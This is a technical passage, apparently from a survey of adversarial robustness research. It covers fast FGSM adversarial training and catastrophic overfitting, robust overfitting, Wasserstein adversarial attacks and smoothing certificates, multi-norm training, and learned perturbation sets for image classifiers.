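2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, and move every value by α = 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
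3. Clip each total change to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the network's weights on the altered images.

At ε = 8/255, the step size α is 10/255. If the gradient for an input value is positive, a perturbation that starts at −5/255 ends at +5/255. One that starts at +3/255 reaches +13/255 and is then clipped to +8/255.

The "free" in the paper's title refers to free adversarial training, a rival method from 2019. It computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass, so an attack step adds almost no computation to a weight update. It uses each batch several times in a row to let the attack build up, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. When it moves to the next batch, it starts from the pixel changes it computed for the previous one.

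Wong and colleagues saw no reason why a perturbation computed for one batch of images should be a good starting point for the next. They suspected that it helped only because it was nonzero, and their CIFAR-10 experiments with perturbations of up to 8/255 supported this. FGSM training that started from zero ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.37% when it started from the previous batch's perturbation and 44.01% when it started from a random one.

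Others had tried a random start in 2017, but with a narrower range of starting points and a step of only half ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, that version averaged 35% accuracy under attack over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The new version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

### How it compares with PGD training

The table shows Wong and colleagues' main results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained every network on one GPU with the same speed-ups and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

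| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

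The paper's summary calls the method "as effective as PGD-based training". It was as effective as Mądry and colleagues' published network, which kept 45.80% accuracy, though under a weaker attack. But PGD training with the same speed-ups scored more than four and a half points higher, while taking almost six times as long.

The two speed-ups came from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. The first is a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, so training takes tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. The next table shows how long each method took to reach about 45% accuracy under PGD.

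| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD with speed-ups | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free with speed-ups | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with speed-ups | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Most of the drop from 83 hours to six minutes therefore came from better training settings and a different network, which cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes. FGSM's single step then made training a little less than three times faster. An epoch of free training takes half as long as an epoch of FGSM training, but free training needs more than five times as many epochs.

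On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at a radius of 2/255 on four GPUs, using smaller images in the early epochs. After 12 hours it had 43.4% accuracy under PGD. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3% without mixed precision, which would have cut the time to 39 hours. Free training was more accurate on unaltered images, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%. At a radius of 4/255, it was also slightly more accurate under attack, at 31.1% compared with 30.2%.

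### An exact check on handwritten digits

A network trained against such a weak attack might only have learned to hide its gradients, like the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. To rule this out, Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, and computed their exact robustness with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method. The solver proved that the FGSM network classified 96.8% of the test digits correctly under any change within a radius of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for the PGD network.

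This is good evidence that FGSM training can produce real robustness. But the proof covers only a third of the training radius of 0.3, because the solver was too slow at the full radius. At that radius, the only evidence is from PGD attacks, which left the FGSM-trained network with 88.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained network with 89.9%. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were too large to verify at any radius.

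### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the first table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training seems to go well for many epochs, and then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was training on images that were no longer adversarial. Judged by training loss alone, the network would have seemed to be improving.

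Wong and colleagues proposed attacking one training batch with five steps of PGD after each epoch and stopping if accuracy collapses, a check that takes little compute. It yielded a network with 38.9% accuracy under attack from the zero-start run and one with 40.4% from the run with a step of 16/255. Both had only 71% accuracy on unaltered images because training had stopped so early. The check also needs a strong enough attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured 86% accuracy under a three-step attack on a network whose accuracy collapsed under ten steps of PGD.

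### Varied examples or shorter steps

Wong and colleagues thought that the training examples had to cover the whole threat model. With a zero start, the network trains almost entirely on the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value is at its limit, and may be robust only there. A step of 16/255 has the same effect because it can carry every value to the limit from any starting point. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the harmful changes did tend to lie further inside the ball than for a robust network.

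Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training but moving each final perturbation to a corner of the ball. Although the network trained only on corners, its accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Variety is therefore unnecessary, at least when the corners are well chosen.

They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter. FGSM treats the loss as linear throughout the ball, and for a smooth loss, the error in that approximation grows roughly with the square of the length of the change. With d pixel values and a step of α = rε, the typical ℓ2 length after clipping is

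$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}\;=\;\varepsilon\sqrt d\;\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac12r^2-\tfrac16r^3}$$

For the recommended r = 1.25, the last square root is 0.89. About five in eight values end up at the limit, and the rest are spread between a quarter of ε and the full ε. The resulting perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. For r = 2, the factor is exactly 1, so the random start does not shorten the perturbation. Training collapsed at this setting.

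If length is what matters, a shorter step without randomness should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255 and reached 45.4% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for random-start training and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step. All three used early stopping. This is strong evidence against the first explanation, because a fixed step from zero gives no more variety than the version that fails.

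They also found that the random start only moves the failure to a larger radius. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. At 16/255, early stopping gave 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger radii.

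To see what changes inside the network, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the ball. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch when the network collapsed, so gradients at nearby points had almost unrelated directions. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could see the cause: one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

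Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but it made training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time FGSM saves.

The ImageNet results fit these explanations less well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, so the fast ImageNet results probably did not depend on the random start. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. From either explanation, we would expect the opposite, though they did not repeat these runs with different random seeds.

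### Collapses that last a few batches

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, measured robustness every ten batches instead of once per epoch. They found that even a successful run with a random start could collapse and then recover within a few batches. In their view, the random start helps because it sometimes restores a useful direction for FGSM after the gradient has become misleading.

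They tested this by removing the random start and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time. When they put the random start back, collapses became much rarer, as one would also expect if shorter changes help. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since one describes why collapses begin and the other why some end.

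Recovery is not reliable in long runs. Li and colleagues set out to train 25 networks for 100 epochs each with a random start, and all of them collapsed by epoch 70. The cyclic schedule in *Fast Is Better Than Free* had usually avoided collapse by finishing within 30 epochs.

### Explanations and remedies since 2025

Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network at short intervals and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights stayed at 44–46% accuracy under attack. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The loss is nearly flat in that direction, so training does little to push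 the weights back.

This suggests resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. Pan tried this on CIFAR-10 with a new training loss. Two of four runs had collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, and Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. Resets can also come too late. In one run, raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by an epoch. The average had also deteriorated by then, and the network ended with 8% accuracy under attack. Resetting does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

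Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that triggers a particular output. They argue that FGSM's changes come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to classify images by it. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify attacked training images at least as well as unaltered ones. At 16/255, their random-start network ended with 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Adding a loss term based on the average change for each class prevented the collapse and left 34% accuracy under ten-step PGD. But accuracy was only 15% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, so much of the apparent robustness was not real.

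*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies the shape of the norm ball. Single-step training collapsed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 but stayed stable for an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. The comparison is uneven because an ℓ2 change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only 0.6/255. The paper's remedy, which needs no noise, measures how concentrated the gradient is in a few values and adapts the training attack's norm accordingly.

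*SORA* (2026) groups the many other remedies by strategy, including randomization and step sizes that adapt during training. One of the simplest is N-FGSM, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes as using stronger noise and leaving out the clipping.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods under equal conditions. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs. Pan and Yao helped develop the LIET method.

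| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 |

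The fast methods all used weight averaging, so the last row is the fair comparison. The 2020 method is more than seven points behind it and varies widely between runs. N-FGSM takes the same time and removes most of the gap and most of the variation. The best fast methods now nearly match PGD training in less than half the time. Pan's method with resets reached 50.45% in about an hour. However, a method that does well on one data set can do poorly on another. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while PGD training with weight averaging scored 26.9% on CIFAR-100.

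### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They found that adversarially trained networks get worse on test images if they train for too long, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least get no worse.

In their main experiment, they trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling. The table shows the lowest and final error under PGD for several data sets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

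| Data set | Norm and radius | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released. Its final error fluctuated by about nine points, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

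Catastrophic overfitting makes a network fail against attacks stronger than the one it trained on, even on the training images, while robust overfitting makes it worse against the same attack, but only on new images. Both can occur in FGSM training. In a 200-epoch run, the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues prevented this by reducing the step size to 7/255, but the error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A cyclic schedule of 50 epochs ended at 53.2%, so the short schedules of fast training can avoid robust overfitting by ending before it starts.

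### Early stopping and the gains of newer algorithms

The obvious remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues concluded that this early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training. TRADES, which had seemed clearly better than PGD training, had a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That result depended on stopping early, since the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper.

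These comparisons use the epoch that did best on the test images, which makes the results slightly too good. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose the epoch for a smaller network. Its test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose by the test images, so the effect was small.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, tuning each one and training to the end. Masking out a random patch of each training image gave a final error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalizing the size of the weights gave 53% or more. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labeled by another network was the only change that clearly improved on early stopping alone. The final error with these images averaged 47.1% but varied a lot from epoch to epoch, and the best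 epoch had an error of 40.2%.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not stop the error from rising, and the lowest error was higher than with a sudden cut. Wider networks had lower errors, but the gap in error between the best and final epochs remained.

Rice and colleagues did not find the cause of robust overfitting, and researchers still disagree about it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and cites work that attributes it to sharp loss landscapes and the memorization of non-robust examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that networks gradually lose features shared by several classes, and that in catastrophic overfitting they lose almost all of these features at once.

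Some newer training methods largely avoid the problem. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports only a minimal gap between the best and final epochs on three data sets. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a bilevel formulation, in which the attacker and the trainer solve separate optimization problems, eliminates the rise in error on CIFAR-10. Early stopping has also become routine. Pan and Yao choose every CIFAR-10 network in their benchmark by its accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images, the same number that Rice and colleagues set aside.

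## Wasserstein distance, several norms at once and learned sets of changes

Nearly all of the group's work on images assumed a norm ball, but Wong and Kolter had doubts about norm balls from the start. They ended their 2017 paper by calling for research on attacks beyond simple norm bounds, such as specially made eyeglasses and rotated photographs. They expected the sets of changes that matter in practice to be far from convex, and so harder to search than a ball.

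In 2019 and 2020 the group tried defining the allowed changes to an image with the Wasserstein distance, a combination of several norm balls, and a set learned from example images. None of these replaced the norm ball, which the 2026 comparisons of certified training and of fast adversarial training still use.

### Measuring how far brightness moves

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a material that has to be carried from one pixel to another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a threat model. They first scale the pixel values so that they add up to 1. A transport plan Π then lists how much brightness moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and the distance between images x and y is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

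$$d_W(x,y)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=y_j$$

C is the distance between the two pixels, so moving all the brightness by one pixel costs 1.

A row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 forms a white bar on the left. The table compares two ways of changing the row.

| Change | New values | ℓ∞ distance | Wasserstein distance |
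|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the bar one pixel to the right | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gray out the whole row | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In the first case, three pixels each hold a third of the brightness, and each third moves one place. In the second, 40% of the brightness moves three places. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is larger in the first case, where it reaches its maximum of 1. It would still be 1 if the bar moved three places, whereas the Wasserstein distance would rise to 3.

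A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

### The projected Sinkhorn iteration

Returning to the allowed set after each PGD step is much harder for a Wasserstein ball than for an ℓ∞ ball, because finding the nearest image within the transport budget is an optimization problem with one variable for every pair of pixels. For a single color channel of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a million variables.

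Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term, which favors plans that spread brightness over many routes. The best plan then has a simple form, with one factor u for each starting pixel, one factor v for each destination and a price ψ on distance:

$$\Pi_{ij}=u_i\;e^{-\psi C_{ij}}\;v_j$$

The projected Sinkhorn iteration finds these numbers by repeating three steps:

1. Set each u so that the brightness leaving a pixel equals that pixel's brightness in the original image.
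2. Set each v so that the brightness arriving at the pixels forms an image close to the one PGD proposed.
3. Raise the price ψ if the plan costs more than the budget ε, and lower it if the plan costs less.

They also allowed brightness to move only within a 5 by 5 window around each pixel, so the computation grows linearly with the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10 the method usually converged in 30 to 40 iterations, each taking about 0.02 seconds for 100 images.

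At radius 0.1, the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. A radius of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify a quarter of the images. Adversarial training with the new attack produced a network with 80.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 76% under attack at radius 0.1. The accuracy of a network certified for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, although its training had not included any Wasserstein attack.

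### Why the first attack was too weak

The entropy term makes the projection approximate, so the resulting image lies inside the ball but may be far from the nearest allowed image. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the projection on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 1.0 around the other should leave it unchanged, because it is already inside the ball. The projected Sinkhorn iteration instead moved it to between 0.36 and 0.56 from the center, depending on the strength of the entropy term. During an attack, each projection therefore pulls the image back toward the original and undoes much of the last gradient step.

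Wu and colleagues replaced it with an exact projection that works on transport plans instead of images. For a fixed penalty on distance, the problem splits into a small, easy problem for each pixel. The algorithm then only has to find the right penalty, which it does by halving an interval, usually 15 times.

With the exact projection, PGD cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the radius that the original attack needed. At 0.005, the original attack left 85.7% accuracy with its published settings and 65.6% with the best settings Wu and colleagues could find. They also produced the first Wasserstein adversarial examples for ImageNet, which reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7% at the same radius, though they tested only 100 images.

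The early defense results were therefore weak evidence of robustness. On MNIST at radius 0.5, a network trained with the projected Sinkhorn attack had 0.6% accuracy under the stronger attacks, compared with 59.7% for a network trained with one of those attacks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005, the accuracies were 41.2% and 56.8%, respectively.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, reached the same conclusion with a different attack. They kept an entropy term but took larger steps, and followed the gradient rather than its sign. At one radius, Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 82% accuracy under the original attack and 20% under the new one.

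Hu and colleagues also corrected two errors in the threat model. The definition rescales every image to a total brightness of 1, so the Wasserstein distance between an image and a dimmed copy is zero. Dividing all the pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test digits. They therefore require the total brightness to stay the same. The second error was that the attack clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 after the projection, which can push an image back out of the ball. This rarely mattered for the original attack, which often used less than half its budget, but with a stronger attack the clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Their version includes the pixel limits in the projection.

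### Shifts and rotations remain outside small Wasserstein balls

The main argument for Wasserstein balls was that they include small shifts, rotations and distortions. Hu and colleagues tested whether training against their attack improves accuracy on images changed in these ways. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on slightly blurred images from 35% to 70%, but on MNIST it lowered accuracy in eight of nine tests with shifted, rotated or blurred digits.

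The distances explain much of this. Shifting an MNIST digit by 5% of the image's width changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 1.0, whereas an attacker could defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a distance of 0.005. A ball large enough to contain a one-pixel shift also contains every other rearrangement of brightness within the same distance, and no network was robust across a ball anywhere near that size. The 5 by 5 window also rules out shifts of more than two pixels.

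Hu and colleagues suggested requiring neighboring pixels to move in similar directions, as they do in a shift or a rotation. But the most direct way to write this requirement makes the set non-convex, so the projection methods no longer apply.

### Certificates from noise in the flow of brightness

Wong and colleagues did not certify anything against Wasserstein attacks. The first step of their dual bound adapts easily to the Wasserstein ball, but the method also needs lower and upper limits on the input to each ReLU. In an evenly lit image of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel holds about 0.1% of the brightness, so moving all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbor changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.001. Each pixel alone can therefore fall to zero or rise far above its original value, and the ReLU limits computed from these pixel ranges are too wide to prove anything.

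Smoothing does not need such intervals. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificate for this threat model, eight months after the attack appeared. It describes a change by the amount of brightness that crosses each boundary between adjacent pixels. When the white bar in the example shifts by one pixel, a third of the brightness crosses each of the first three boundaries. These flows add up to 1, which is the Wasserstein distance. In general, the distance is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any list of flows that produces the change, if a diagonal move counts as one horizontal and one vertical step.

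This turns the problem into one that smoothing could already solve. The defender adds random Laplace noise to the flows, so the base classifier votes on images in which a little brightness has moved between neighbors. If the winning class has a share p of the vote and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This radius already allows for the fact that the attack measures diagonal moves in a straight line.

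On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified the correct label for half the test digits at a radius of 0.0132 or more, with 98% accuracy on unaltered digits. Adding noise to each pixel separately gave a radius of at most 0.0062. Noise in the flows distorts the image less because it cancels out within a region. The total brightness of a patch k pixels wide changes only through flows across its edges, so its variance is 4kσ², compared with k²σ² when noise is added to each pixel.

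For CIFAR-10 the corresponding radius was 0.000223, with 78% accuracy. That is less than a quarter of 0.001, the smallest radius Wu and colleagues tested, at which an ordinary network kept 30% accuracy. Levine and Feizi noted that their MNIST classifier withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than its certified radius, but they used the original weak attack, so the true gap is probably smaller.

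*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the attack and the smoothing defense to sequences of measurements. Smoothing improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks but gave no reasonable protection at a distance of about 0.06, and the paper calls the defense's success "limited".

### Training against three norms at once

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter kept norm balls but let the attacker choose among three. For CIFAR-10, the change to an image had to lie within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or an ℓ1 radius of 12. The ℓ1 ball allows drastic changes to a few pixels. A network counts as correct on an image only if it withstands every attack in all three balls.

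Robustness to one norm often carries over poorly to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. They also proposed two ways to train against several norms, both of which run a separate PGD attack for each norm. One trains on the result with the highest loss, and the other trains on all of them.

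Maini and colleagues combined the attacks into one, which they called multi steepest descent. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest for its length in that norm, then project the result onto that norm's ball.
3. Compute the loss at the three resulting images and continue from the one with the highest loss.

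The steps for the three norms can differ a lot. If the gradient for two pixel values is (3, 1), the ℓ∞ step changes both by the same amount, the ℓ2 step changes the first three times as much as the second, and the ℓ1 step changes only the first. An attack that uses only the ℓ∞ norm must keep taking ℓ∞ steps even when they stop raising the loss, while the combined attack can switch to another norm. Every candidate lies in one of the three balls, so the final image does too.

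The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the result against all attacks on MNIST. The MNIST radii were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2.0 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks | All attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% | 0.4% |
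| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

Multi steepest descent came within three points of the specialized network on ℓ∞ attacks and did much better on ℓ1 attacks. The better of the two simpler methods differed between the data sets, so a user could not know in advance which to choose.

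On MNIST, many networks trained with the simpler methods withstood gradient-based attacks but not a gradient-free one, a sign that training had partly masked their gradients. The simpler methods were also hard to tune. Training on the worst of three attacks exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings Maini and colleagues tried, whereas multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

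These results are empirical, not certified. Maini and colleagues used a broad set of attacks with ten random restarts, but on only 1,000 test images. They cite separate work by Croce and Hein on provable robustness for all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1. *Toward Efficient Robust Training Against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (2022) addressed the same problem and criticized how much computation it takes to train with multi-step attacks. A union of norm balls still leaves out rotations and changes in the weather.

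### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, stopped trying to describe the changes with a formula. Nobody can write down an equation for all the ways fog may alter a photograph, but it is possible to collect pairs of images with and without fog. They trained a generator g on such pairs. It takes an original image x and a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, and produces an altered image. The threat model is everything the generator can produce from a ball of latent vectors:

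$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x)\;:\;\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. During training, an encoder looks at both images in a pair and proposes a Gaussian distribution of latent vectors that describe the change. The generator has to reconstruct the altered image from the original and a vector drawn from this distribution. A third network, the prior, sees only the original and predicts which latent vectors are plausible. The training loss penalizes poor reconstructions and any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior's. This keeps the vectors for real changes close to the center of the prior, which is also the center of the ball. (The formula above leaves out this shift of the center and the scaling that goes with it.)

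Wong and Kolter require two properties of a learned set:

- **Necessary subset:** for every real altered image, the set contains an image close to it. An attack on the set then doesn't overlook real changes.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** real altered images are likely to come up when someone draws latent vectors at random. Random samples are then useful as extra training data.

They proved that an autoencoder with a low enough training loss has both properties. The bound for the second property is weaker by a factor that grows exponentially with the mismatch between encoder and prior. Both properties can also be measured on images held out from training.

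They set ε to the radius of the smallest ball that contained the encoder's central vector for every pair in a validation set. This can make the set of changes too large, but they preferred that to a set that misses real changes.

### Results for corrupted photographs and changes of lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used an existing collection of artificially corrupted images, with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion at the highest severity. The ball's radius was 28, but three quarters of the corruptions lay within 10.2 of the center, half within 3.9 and a quarter within 2.7. A radius of 5 included all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but left out frost, fog and snow.

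They then ran ordinary ℓ2 PGD on the latent vector instead of the pixels and used this attack for adversarial training. In the table, "new corruptions" are three kinds absent from training, and the last two columns give accuracy under attack at two latent radii.

| Training | Unaltered images | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
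| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training in the learned set lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point, a much smaller drop than adversarial training in a norm ball usually causes. Training on random samples gave almost the same benefit on ordinary corruptions, so the attack mattered mainly for worst-case robustness at the larger radius. The comparison with ℓ∞ training is uneven because that network was never trained on corrupted images and its designers had a different goal.

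The second data set had about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. At the full latent radius of 17, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs. Training on the photographs did better under ordinary changes of lighting, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7% for adversarial training.

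### What a certificate means for a learned set

Wong and Kolter also certified these classifiers by smoothing, adding Gaussian noise to the latent vector instead of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 1.22 gave a certified accuracy of 66.1% at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at radius 3.9. Raising σ to 3.19 increased certified accuracy at radius 3.9 to 39.4%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.0% to 86.7%. They could not certify any image at radius 10.2 with any of the networks. For the lighting data, they certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the real lighting changes.

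These certificates prove less than they seem to, because the smoothing theorem relies on changes adding up, and a learned generator's changes need not. In pixel space, adding an attacker's change and then the defender's noise gives the same image as adding their sum. The flows in Levine and Feizi's method add up in the same way. But suppose a learned generator adds fog of thickness z, and z = 0.3 blends a photograph 30% of the way toward white. Applying the generator twice at 0.3 gives a blend of 51%, whereas applying it once at 0.6 gives 60%.

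For a learned set, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the vote stays the same when the defender starts from the original photograph and moves the center of the latent noise by up to the certified radius. A deployed system receives the foggy photograph and applies its noise to it. Unless the generator combines changes by adding their latent vectors, this is a different vote, which the certificate doesn't cover.

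Even if a generator combined changes this way, the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. A real foggy photograph may be close to one of these without matching it. A generator that never changed anything would make every classifier certifiable at any radius, so the certificate is only as informative as the evidence that the set contains real changes. That evidence is statistical and comes from the kinds of change in the collected pairs. With σ = 0.84, the smoothed network correctly classified 92.5% of images with known corruptions but only 84.2% of those with new ones.

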